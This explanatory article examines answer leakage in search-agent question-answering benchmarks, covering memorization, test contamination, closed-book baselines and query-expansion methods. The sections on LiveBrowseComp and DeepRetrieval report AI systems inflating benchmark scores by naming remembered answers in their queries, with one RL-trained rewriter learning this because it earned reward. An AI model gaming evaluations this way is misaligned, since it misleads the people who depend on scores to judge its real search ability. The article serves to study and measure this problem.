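# Answer leakage and shortcut queries in question-answering benchmarks that use search

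## How search-based question answering is scored, and how a query can give away the answer

In search-based question answering, a computer program answers factual questions using documents that it looks up as it works. The program is now usually a large language model with access to a search engine. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and often take a high score as a sign that a model finds and combines evidence well. But a model can also score well by putting the answer, or something one step away from it, into its search query before any page it has retrieved supports it. This is one form of answer leakage, which occurs whenever the correct answer reaches the model, its query or its retrieved pages by a route that the benchmark was not designed to test.

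### The search loop

In the simplest systems, each question leads to one search. The system sends a query, which is a piece of text, to a retriever, which compares it with a collection of documents and returns the best matches. A language model then uses the question and those documents to write an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its name and used Wikipedia as the document collection, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.

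Lewis and colleagues also distinguished a model's parametric memory, the facts it absorbed in training and stores in its numerical weights, from the non-parametric memory of the document index. A correct answer can come from either and reads the same in both cases. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. A program that could only copy answers out of documents would have scored zero in those cases. Parametric memory or partial clues in the documents could explain the correct answers, and the score does not separate the two.

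A search agent answers a question by repeating a cycle of reasoning, action and observation, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. The model reasons about what it has so far and picks an action. It may search, which returns a ranked list of links with short snippets, or visit, which opens one of the pages. The model adds the result, called the observation, to its working text and starts the next round, until it decides to give a final answer. The trajectory is the ordered record of the visible reasoning, queries, results and answer. Agents in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents really search, could take up to 250 steps per question.

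The 2020 design ran a single search and used the question itself as the query, so the model could not add anything to it. An agent that searches many times writes every query and can include any information or guesses it already has.

### The same query as a shortcut and as ordinary search

An invented example is the question "In which town was the designer of the Aldbury footbridge born?" The designer is Margaret Rennick, and the answer is Kelso. Neither name appears in the question. The solver is supposed to find a page that names Rennick as the designer, then another that gives her birthplace.

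The query "Aldbury footbridge designer" uses only information from the question. "Margaret Rennick birthplace" is a near-neighbour query because it names something the solver was supposed to discover, one step from the answer. "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" is an answer-naming query because it contains the answer.

| Query | If the model added the names from memory | If an earlier result supplied the names |
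|---|---|---|
| "Aldbury footbridge designer" | No names added | No names added |
| "Margaret Rennick birthplace" | Shortcut: the agent skips finding out who designed the bridge | Ordinary search: the obvious next step |
| "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" | Shortcut: the search can only confirm a guess, or fail to | Ordinary search: a check against another source |

Whether a query is a shortcut depends on what came before it in the trajectory as well as on its text. For example, an agent whose first query is "Margaret Rennick birthplace" has skipped the searching needed to identify Rennick. If the agent has already found Rennick's name on a local history page, the same query is what a careful human researcher would type next.

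*FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building training questions that resist shortcuts, turns this into a formal rule. Its reference solver has no prior knowledge of the question. The solver may use a name or number in a query only if it appears in the question or in earlier retrieved evidence, and may answer only after retrieved evidence has verified the answer. A question's difficulty is the number of retrieval calls this solver needs. The footbridge question takes two calls if no single result links the bridge to Kelso, because the solver cannot search for Rennick until it has retrieved her name. A model that remembers Rennick needs one call, and one that remembers Kelso needs none. The reference solver is an idealization that defines what "skipping a step" means, and Deng and colleagues do not propose it as a way to run a real agent on the open web.

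### Where the answer can come from

Of these routes, researchers have argued most about model memory. If the training text included a page about Rennick, the model may have memorized where she was born, even if nobody leaked the benchmark. Adding memorized information to a query is called knowledge injection. *LiveBrowseComp* uses the term intrinsic knowledge dependence for agents that guess from memory and search mainly to confirm. How much a model can answer from memory varies a lot with the questions. When *DeepStress* (2026) replaced every relevant document with an incorrect one, its models still answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia, but almost none from BrowseComp-Plus, a newer and harder set.

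The wording of the question can also make the answer too easy to find. If the question had mentioned "the Rennick footbridge at Aldbury", it would have revealed the near neighbour, and even the reference solver might have searched for it at once. Deng and colleagues call such names and numbers exposed constants. A clue can be too specific without naming anyone. For example, anyone with a map could find Kelso from the question "In which abbey town, where the Teviot meets the Tweed, was the designer born?" without identifying the bridge.

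The answer should usually come from a page the agent has already retrieved. Such a page becomes a shortcut when it alone supplies facts that the question's writer expected the agent to gather from several pages. For example, a tourist leaflet that mentions "the footbridge by Kelso-born Margaret Rennick" gives both her name and her birthplace, so a question meant to take two steps takes only one. In that case the agent has done nothing odd, and the question was easier than its writer thought.

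The last route is a published copy of the test. Benchmark questions end up on dataset-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and on exam-preparation sites and forums, sometimes with the answers. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns one of these copies. A copy can also contaminate the results earlier, if it is in the model's training data. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on evaluating search agents, treats these as two channels of one threat. The routes overlap because a test copy that a model saw in training will look like ordinary memory in the trajectory.

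### BrowseComp

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI researchers released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers, and the benchmark's makers confirmed that the ChatGPT of the time could not solve them, with or without browsing. A typical question gives several vague clues about one unnamed thing, such as a school that held a three-day event in one year and a graduation ceremony in the next. BrowseComp has since become much easier for the best systems, and Deng and colleagues list a score of 91.2% for the Chinese model Kimi-K3.

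The original BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, and agents search the live web, so it is impossible to say which documents an agent should have found. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a fixed corpus, a set of documents that every system searches instead of the web. It keeps the 830 questions for which human annotators could verify a full set of supporting documents. The corpus mixes those documents with misleading ones, for a total of 100,195 documents. The annotation took 14 students more than 400 hours.

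### Two scores that can come apart

With a fixed corpus, researchers can score both whether the final answer is right and whether the system retrieved the gold evidence, the documents that the benchmark's makers marked as supporting the correct answer.

Older work on retrieval, such as *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021), reports the share of questions for which at least one of the top *k* passages contains a correct answer. This can overstate how well retrieval works, because a passage can contain the word "Kelso" and have nothing to do with Rennick. Chen and colleagues instead use human labels, which mark a document as evidence if it supports any step of the reasoning. Gold documents are the evidence documents that contain the final answer, even if only implicitly. If the answer is the number of papers someone has published, a page that lists the papers counts as gold.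 Recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent retrieved over all its searches.

Small differences in that definition can change recall substantially. The benchmark's corpus often holds several documents with the same answer, and *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports recall of 44% when a system must retrieve all of them and 80% when any one is enough. Final-answer accuracy was 79% under both rules.

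Another language model usually scores the final answer by comparing it with the reference answer and marking it right or wrong. It does not consider how the agent got there. Since an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, researchers often run each question several times. Pass@4 is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly at least once in four attempts, and avg@4 is the average accuracy over the four attempts. If an agent answers one question correctly in all four attempts and another in only one, its pass@4 over the two is 100% and its avg@4 is 62.5%. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5 with search tools scores 73.0% on BrowseComp by pass@4 and 60.4% by avg@4. Pass@4 rewards guessing more than avg@4 does, because one lucky guess in four attempts earns full credit.

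Good retrieval and correct answers do not always go together. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions with each of three commercial search services. It answered 25, 25 and 26 correctly. A separate model then judged everything the agent had seen, and found support for the correct answer on 33, 24 and 19 questions respectively. With the third service, at least seven correct answers therefore came without any support that the judge could identify. The agent may have answered from memory or inferred the answers from partial clues, or the judge may have made mistakes. More often, the agent answered incorrectly even though the text of the right answer appeared somewhere in what it had retrieved. This happened on more than 50 questions with each service.

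Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found a similar gap when they gave agents a wrong answer as a starting hint. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of gold documents by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0, so the extra evidence may have had no effect on accuracy.

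Because answers and retrieval are scored separately, leakage can inflate either score alone. An agent that remembers the answer is Kelso can run one useless search, answer "Kelso", and get full marks for the answer with a recall of zero. An agent with only a hunch might instead search for "Margaret Rennick born Kelso". The query shares most of its words with the page that holds the answer, so the retriever returns that page and recall goes up, although the agent discovered nothing. The agent may still fail to answer. In one test by Pagadala and colleagues, an agent was given the decisive passage at the start, but in 19 of 51 episodes it kept searching until its budget ran out and returned no answer.

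Leaked answers could inflate scores substantially, because the main difficulty of these questions is finding the evidence. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it a simple keyword search engine, and 93.49% when they gave it all the supporting documents. A query that already contains the answer, or something close to it, can close much of that gap.

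### What makes a score valid

Whether any of this is a defect in a benchmark depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, bring to machine learning an idea from psychological and educational testing: validity is a property of the interpretation that people place on a score, and a test is not valid or invalid in itself. They write the relation as

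*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M*(*F*) stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for additional assumptions, and *I* for the inference someone wants to draw. The broader the inference, the more assumptions it needs, and a single failed assumption can undo it. Their procedure is to state the intended inference, list the conditions it requires, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence will bear.

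Suppose an agent is marked correct on 60 of 100 questions like the footbridge one. One interpretation is that it answers about 60% of such questions correctly. This holds only if the questions are a fair and large enough sample, the scorer marks them properly, and the agent had no access to the answer key. For this interpretation, it does not matter whether the agent looked Kelso up or remembered it, because a user who wants to know where Rennick was born gets the right town either way.

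The same 60% could also be taken to mean that the agent is good at finding facts it does not know. That follows only if the agent did not already know the answer or something close to it, and the wording did not give either away. Suppose there are 100 questions and the agent's closed-book accuracy, its score with no search and no supplied documents, is 40%. If it still gets those 40 right when it searches, it found 20 of the 60 answers it did not know, or a third. On the same assumption, a rival that scores 55% with search and 5% closed-book found 50 of 95, or more than half. The rival is therefore the better searcher, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

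Even this subtraction is too simple, because it assumes that searching never makes a model abandon a correct answer. It also misses partial recall. A model that remembers Margaret Rennick but not where she was born will fail the closed-book test, but will still skip half of the search.

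## The view that answer-naming queries measure memory instead of search

Some researchers argue that high scores on search benchmarks increasingly reflect what models memorized in training. On this view, an agent that searches for "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" before it has read anything has already answered the question from memory, and the search only checks that answer. Scores then rise as newer models are trained on more of the web, even if none of them gets better at searching.

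*LiveBrowseComp* makes the fullest case for this view with its account of intrinsic knowledge dependence. The paper treats this as a separate problem from contamination, since a check for copied test items cannot detect what a model learned from general reading. The account also predicts that when an agent relies on memory and the fact lies outside its knowledge, it will have no good guess to confirm and its search will fail.

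To test this, the researchers took away the agents' tools, then took away the evidence, and finally traced where the agents' queries came from.

### Answering with no search

The researchers disabled all tools and gave six models the questions from four benchmarks: BrowseComp; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. They gave each model four attempts at each question and instructed it to use only its own knowledge and to make its "best educated guess" when uncertain.

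Pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across the 24 model-benchmark pairs and averaged 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. For comparison, human annotators with a web browser, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried.

The four benchmarks differ in relevance here. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning, so a model that does well on it without searching has still shown the abilities it is meant to test. The BrowseComp results matter more because BrowseComp's questions were designed to require browsing.

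*LiveBrowseComp* also points out that the models with the most knowledge do not gain the most from search. On BrowseComp, tools added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's. Part of this difference arises because MiniMax had less room to improve. It gained 51% of the points still available, and DeepSeek gained 62%. In the closed-book runs, the researchers turned off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning but let the GLM and Kimi models reason at length, so DeepSeek may know more than its closed-book score of 20.4% suggests.

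Pass@4 overstates how reliably a model can answer from memory. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, chance of being right at least once in four attempts. A 10% chance per attempt becomes 34.4%. The model would need some relevant knowledge to guess an obscure surname even at these rates, but a single attempt would be correct far less often than the pass@4 score suggests.

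High closed-book scores could also come from benchmark questions in the training data. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. A closed-book test cannot distinguish leaked answers from general knowledge. Every model scored below 2% without tools on the paper's new questions, but those questions were both unleaked and about recent events, so the low scores are consistent with either explanation.

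MiniMax's score is a reason to take leakage seriously. In the paper's comparison of six open models on BrowseComp questions without tools, MiniMax scored highest, although each of the others has more than three times as many parameters. The other five scored between 19.7% and 25.5%. Larger models usually store more facts, so if general training data explained the scores, MiniMax should have been near the bottom. Its lead would be easier to explain if its training data included BrowseComp questions or close imitations of them. This is only an inference from one outlier, and the paper does not test it.

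Whether a model saw the test items in training or learned the facts from other text, the answers came from memory, so the objection to treating BrowseComp scores as a measure of search ability still holds. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because keeping test items out of training data would fix leakage but wouldn't stop a model from answering with facts it learned elsewhere.

### A conflicting result on BrowseComp-Plus

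*DeepStress* reports nearly the opposite result. Its researchers asked each system to answer 200 random questions from BrowseComp-Plus directly, without a search tool. GPT-5-nano scored 0% and GPT-5-mini 2%, and more reasoning effort made no difference to either. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored 0% or 1%. *LiveBrowseComp* reports closed-book scores of 20% to 44% on the same benchmark.

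The number of attempts explains some of this gap. The range of 20% to 44% matches the paper's pass@4 scores, while *DeepStress* reports plain accuracy. But a question counts toward pass@4 only if at least one of the four attempts is right, so a model's average accuracy must be at least a quarter of its pass@4 score. That average is at least 4.9% for Kimi-K2.5, the weakest of the large models, and at least 11.1% for MiniMax, while most of the small models scored zero.

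The prompts also differed. One study told models to commit to a best guess, while the other describes its instruction only as asking for a direct answer. A cautious model might guess under the first prompt but decline to answer under the second. The wording did not generally stop models from using their memory, since GPT-5-mini answered 61% to 69% of HotpotQA questions under the same conditions. But it could still have mattered on BrowseComp-Plus, where a model is likely to be much less confident.

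The choice of models is probably the main cause of the gap. The two closed-book tests have no models in common. *LiveBrowseComp* used models with 230 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, while *DeepStress* used OpenAI's two small GPT-5 models and even smaller open models. Small models would be expected to lack obscure facts about schools, films and local events. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by running both groups with the same prompt and number of attempts, so it is unknown how much of the gap each difference explains.

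*DeepStress* explains its low scores differently, saying that the BrowseComp-Plus corpus is too recent for current models to know. This is hard to accept because many of the 2025 benchmark's questions concern much older events, such as a graduation ceremony in 2003. It is safer to conclude that these particular models could not answer from memory. The paper advises against using HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without a closed-book baseline, and the large models' results suggest the same precaution for BrowseComp-Plus.

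### Searching after the evidence is gone

In the second test, agents could search normally but could not find the answer. The researchers built a search index from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus and left out every document that annotators had marked as evidence or gold. The index still held irrelevant documents and hard negatives, which look relevant to a question but do not help answer it. All six models did worse than they had without search.

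| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Evidence-blocked pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

If both of MiniMax's scores cover the same questions, it could give the right answer to at least 36.5% of them from memory but not in four attempts with a search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent would discount unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer. Since these agents did not, the paper concludes that they use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation.

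The drop fits that account, but an agent that knew none of the answers and relied entirely on what it read would also score close to zero once the evidence was gone. The drop also shows that what the agents retrieved affected their answers, which counts against the simplest version of the memory view. If remembered answers were enough to produce the scores, blocking the evidence should have lowered them only slightly.

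It is also unclear why the answers went missing. An agent may have followed a hard negative to a wrong answer, or it may have recalled the right answer but withheld it because it found no supporting evidence. The instructions encouraged the second outcome. For most models, the search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation", whereas the closed-book prompt included an instruction to guess. A model whose best guess is Kelso would get full marks for giving that answer in the closed-book test. In the blocked test, it might instead report that it could not confirm the birthplace, a response many users would prefer but the judge would mark wrong.

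Pagadala and colleagues gave four open-weight models passages that were likely to be on topic for a BrowseComp-Plus question but did not contain the answer. Gemma declined to answer in 57.8% of its responses, Qwen3.5 in 41.8%, gpt-oss in 31.9% and Nemotron in 0.6%. With no passages, Gemma declined in 8.5% and Qwen3.5 in 2.0%, so the unhelpful text seems to have made these two models much more likely to decline. The comparison is rough because every run without passages included a wrong answer as a hint, while only some of the runs with passages did. The models also could not search. Pagadala and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had already answered incorrectly from memory, so the experiment cannot show how often a model gives up a correct answer.

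Refusals were even more common in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), a paper on searching with logical keyword conditions. The researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. On average, one system refused to answer 77% of the time and gave wrong, unsupported answers 13% of the time. The other refused 83% of the time and gave such answers 8% of the time.

Other agents rarely abstain. *EchoSpec* (2026), which studies how search agents weigh primary evidence against repeated claims, found that its models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the primary evidence was missing than when it was present. Training can make agents abstain even less. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model initially abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. After 100 steps of Search-R1, a training method that rewards correct final answers,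 it abstained on 3% to 14%.

*DeepStress* shows that agents behave very differently when every document is irrelevant. Search-R1's released agent answered incorrectly in 79.2% of runs across HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus and never abstained. GPT-5-mini abstained in 44.0% of runs at low reasoning effort. At high effort, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 100 searches in 70.0% of runs. All of these outcomes count as failures if only accuracy is measured.

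The same experiments provide some evidence for distraction. The agent DR-Tulu answered incorrectly in 33.8% of runs when its documents were irrelevant and in 59.1% when they were relevant but false. Hard negatives fall between these conditions, since they look relevant but need not contain false statements. They could plausibly lead an agent away from a correct guess more often than random documents.

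The blocked-search scores are therefore weak evidence for intrinsic knowledge dependence until someone separates wrong answers from withheld ones. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), which studies how agents react when a search tool refuses a request, used a method that could do this. It removed the gold passages from a Wikipedia index and confirmed that nothing returned to the agent contained the answer, so any correct answer had to come from memory. It then recorded each run as correct, wrong, an abstention or no answer. Scoring MiniMax's runs this way would show whether the model replaced remembered answers with wrong ones or withheld them. Giving the same instruction about guessing in the closed-book and blocked-search tests would remove the other difference between them.

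### Where the queries come from

In the third test, the researchers looked at how agents searched BrowseComp-Plus with the evidence in place. They classified each query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, or retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

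This is good evidence that agents follow their own ideas more than leads from the pages they read. It is weaker evidence that they already know the answers, because their ideas may be wrong. Suppose an agent wrongly suspects that Hugh Carrow designed the Aldbury footbridge and searches for "Hugh Carrow birthplace". The query is model-originated, but it brings the agent no closer to Kelso and cannot inflate its score. *LiveBrowseComp* does not report how many queries contained the correct answer or a near neighbour. A name could also first appear in an agent's reasoning because the agent deduced it from clues on a page. The share of queries that were shortcuts from memory could therefore be far below one half.

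The researchers also checked whether agents used supporting evidence once they had found it. They counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

These rates may be too low, because an agent can return to a page after more than three rounds, and a document that repeats a fact the agent already has gives it nothing new to use. Selvam and Ghosh's results suggest that unused evidence mostly lowers scores, so even accurate rates would support the memory view only if low evidence use were common in runs that ended with a correct answer. The paper does not report rates for those runs separately.

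The lengths of the runs are more direct evidence of guessing and checking. On BrowseComp, agents finished a noticeable number of questions in very few turns, as they would if they suspected the answer and needed only a search or two to confirm it. Such short runs largely disappeared on the paper's new questions. Human solvers took about as long on either set, so it is unlikely that agents finished some BrowseComp questions quickly just because those questions were easy.

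### When a model writes the document it is looking for

Memory can also improve retrieval. Query expansion is an older technique in which a system adds text to a query before searching. In recent versions, a language model writes a short document that answers the question, and the system uses that document to search for real ones. Developers call these generated documents hypothetical and accept that they may contain errors. They assume that a plausible imitation still resembles the real page closely enough to find it.

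*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the documents that language models generate for search are really hypothetical or reproduce memorized facts. The study tested two methods with seven language models. Query2doc joins the generated text to five copies of the original query and runs a keyword search. HyDE converts the query and the generated text into numerical vectors and searches with their average. The task was fact verification, in which a system retrieves evidence about a claim and then decides whether the claim is true. The three benchmarks were FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia; SciFact, which uses scientific abstracts; and AVeriTeC, which uses web documents.

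Yoon and colleagues used an entailment test to detect remembered facts. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Rennick was born in Kelso in 1841" entails "Rennick was born in Kelso", but not the other way round. They split each generated document into sentences and removed those that nearly copied the claim. GPT-4o-mini then compared every remaining sentence with every piece of gold evidence and labelled the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A claim counted as matched if the gold evidence entailed at least one generated sentence.

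The share of claims with matches ranged from 27.6%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash with HyDE on SciFact, to 83.5%, for GPT-4o-mini with HyDE on FEVER. The table shows the share of gold evidence that appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the documents.

| Benchmark and method | Claim alone | Expanded, all claims | Expanded, matched claims | Expanded, unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
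| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 23.4% |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 50.8% |

Query expansion improved the overall results, but on unmatched claims, retrieval was worse than the average for searching with the claim alone. Final verdict accuracy followed the same pattern. Yoon and colleagues conclude that average gains were consistent only when the generated text included something that the gold evidence entailed, and that leaked knowledge may have inflated the reported benefits of query expansion. However, on unmatched claims, HyDE with Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 58.7% on SciFact, compared with 55.1% for the claim alone, and several other models beat the FEVER baseline.

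To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers labelled 200 sentence pairs by hand. GPT-4o-mini's labels had an F1 score of 0.8 against theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also read the documents generated by both methods for 500 AVeriTeC claims and judged whether each contained all or part of any gold evidence. The two readers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They found matches for 50.8% of claims with Query2doc and 59.6% with HyDE, close to the automatic estimates, and claims with matches again did better.

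These checks show that the labels are reasonably accurate, but a match does not always mean that the model remembered something. When a claim is true, the gold evidence usually entails both the claim and its paraphrases. The filter removed only near copies, so a model that knew nothing about the subject could still produce a match by restating a true claim in different words.

A larger problem is that Yoon and colleagues compare expansion on unmatched claims with the baseline, ordinary search, on all claims. Unmatched claims may be harder, because a model is less likely to know about an obscure subject and a search engine may also have more trouble finding evidence about it.

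In the FEVER results for Query2doc, about 76% of the claims were matched. Suppose that searching with the claim alone would have found 35.1% of the evidence for matched claims and 18.4% for unmatched ones. The overall figure would then be about 31%, as reported, and expansion would have added 5.4 points to both groups, helping just as much when the model had reproduced none of the evidence. The reported averages cannot rule this out. The baseline score on the unmatched claims alone would show whether expansion helped there.

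## The view that guessing first and then checking is a legitimate way to search

Yoon and colleagues counted remembered facts in a generated document as leakage, but developers who use the technique on purpose consider them helpful. In their view, anyone who searches starts from what they already believe, and an answer is good if it is correct and evidence supports it, whether the searcher thought of it before or after reading that evidence. If an agent searches for "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" and finds a parish record that confirms she was born there, its answer meets this standard.

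### What a guess is worth

Users rarely mind how an agent found a well-supported answer, and human experts also work from hunches. For example, a doctor who suspects a particular disease orders a test for it rather than every available test.

Outside knowledge often improves a query without revealing the answer. In one test of DeepRetrieval, a system that trains a language model to write search queries, the task was to find 27 medical papers on whether the drug desmopressin reduces the need for blood transfusions around surgery. GPT-4o's query required the words "perioperative", "desmopressin" and "blood transfusion", and it found four of the papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's query also accepted "surgery" and "DDAVP", another name for the drug, and it found 20. The question contained neither term. Deng and colleagues' rule allows their reference solver to use only names from the question or from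 earlier results, so it would exclude "DDAVP", even though any pharmacist would use that name.

The example supports using memory to write queries more than it supports naming a suspected answer in them, because a synonym is not the answer. The argument for naming a suspected answer is that it can reduce the number of queries. Suppose a full search for Rennick's birthplace takes 40 queries, checking one guess takes two, and the guess is right with probability *p*. Guessing first takes 2 + (1 − *p*) × 40 queries on average, which is less than 40 whenever *p* is above 5%. Even a weak hunch is therefore worth checking, provided the check is reliable and a failed guess doesn't mislead the rest of the search.

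Guessing first and then checking suits BrowseComp unusually well, because its answers are hard to find but easy to check. Supporters of this view argue that an agent with a limited budget should guess on such questions, and that if the benchmark's users wanted to measure something else, they should have written different questions.

### How a likely answer improves the match

Putting a guessed answer into a search query is older than search agents. In 2020, Mao and colleagues openly made it part of generation-augmented retrieval, which was meant to help keyword search, which takes little computation, compete with newer vector-based retrievers. They trained a language model to take a question and generate a likely answer, a sentence likely to contain the answer, and the likely title of a passage containing it. Their system added each of these to the question, ran a separate keyword search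 for each version and merged the results.

It works because of how keyword search scores a passage. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from every query word *t* that the passage *d* contains:

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ idf(*t*) × *g*(*t*, *d*)

Here *g* grows with the number of times the word occurs in the passage, but levels off, and is adjusted for the passage's length. The weight idf(*t*) is roughly ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for much more than common ones.

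Suppose a collection has 21 million passages, of which a million contain "born", 300 contain "Aldbury" and 500 contain "Kelso". The weights of these words are about 3.0, 11.2 and 10.6. The passage the agent needs reads "Margaret Rennick, engineer, was born in Kelso", and the only useful word it shares with the original question is "born". If *g* is 1 throughout, it scores 3.0 and ranks below any passage that mentions Aldbury, such as one about the village's duck pond, which scores 11.2. Adding "Kelso" to the query raises the Rennick passage's score to 13.6, above the duck pond passage. A wrong guess, such as "Melrose", would raise the scores of passages about Melrose just as much.

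Vector search needs a different explanation, because it compares whole texts and not individual words. An encoder, which is a neural network that converts text into a list of numbers, places texts with similar content close together. Questions and the passages that answer them are often some way apart, since one asks for a fact and the other states it among many others. HyDE, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, narrows that distance by averaging the question's vector with those of several generated passages. With *f* for the encoder, *q* for the question and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ for the generated passages, the search vector is

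*v* = (*f*(*q*) + *f*(*g*₁) + … + *f*(*g*ₙ)) / (*n* + 1)

The system then returns the real passages with vectors closest to *v*. A made-up biography of a Victorian bridge engineer will have a vector close to those of real ones, even if it gives the wrong birthplace. Gao and colleagues argued that the encoder acts as a filter, because a short vector keeps the general subject of a text but loses many of its incorrect details.

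On that account, the guess has to be realistic but doesn't have to be right. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that a right guess helps more, and *Crafting the Path* (2024), a study of query rewriting, found the same thing more directly. It tested three methods of rewriting queries with language models, replacing the answer with a blank marker wherever a query contained it. Removing the answers lowered two measures of ranking quality for all three methods. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, and nDCG@10 gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the first ten results.

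The blanked query is otherwise identical, so this comparison avoids the differences in question difficulty that weaken Yoon and colleagues' results. Some of the loss could come from the marker itself, a meaningless token in the middle of a query. *Crafting the Path* also separated the questions each model could answer without search from those it could not. With two small models, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, the paper's own rewriting method beat earlier ones on the questions the models could not answer, so a rewriter can still be useful when a model cannot answer from memory.

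### DeepRetrieval

In these methods, a person decides that the model should write down a likely answer. *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with a newer one, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite queries and reward it directly for good retrieval. Nobody tells this model to guess, so if it does, it is because guessing earned rewards.

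DeepRetrieval, released in March 2025, is the clearest case. Its developers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and gave it no examples of good queries. The model reads a question, reasons in writing and then writes a query. The system runs the query, calculates a reward from the results and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write queries like the successful ones.

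For question answering, the developers used three datasets and a copy of Wikipedia. The reward depended on the rank of the first passage that contained the text of any accepted answer. The model earned 5 points if that passage was in the top five, 4 if it was in the top 20, 2 in the top 50 and 1 in the top 100. It earned smaller rewards down to position 3,000 and lost 3.5 points for anything worse. According to Jiang, one of the developers, the trained model did about as well at this task as the far larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

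The developers devised a cleaning test to measure how much of this success came from knowledge injection:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the original question, the rewritten query and the list of accepted answers.
2. It decides whether any part of the query matches or paraphrases an accepted answer, and whether the model could have derived that part from the question without prior knowledge.
3. If the query contains an answer that the question could not have supplied, Claude deletes those words and leaves the rest alone.
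4. The search runs again with the cleaned query, and the developers compare the two results.

In the example that Claude received with its instructions, the question is how many people lived in New York City in 2020, and cleaning removes "8 million" from the rewritten query. Cleaning removes only the answer, so "Margaret Rennick born Kelso" would become "Margaret Rennick born", which still contains a remembered name.

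| Dataset | DeepRetrieval queries with an injected answer | Retrieval after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.1% | Remained fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | Fell sharply |
| SQuAD | 4.6% | Changed little |

In a more detailed account of the same test, the developers report higher rates of 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%, but the datasets rank in the same order. By either count, the model named the answer in at least a large minority of its TriviaQA queries, and most of its improvement on that dataset depended on doing so.

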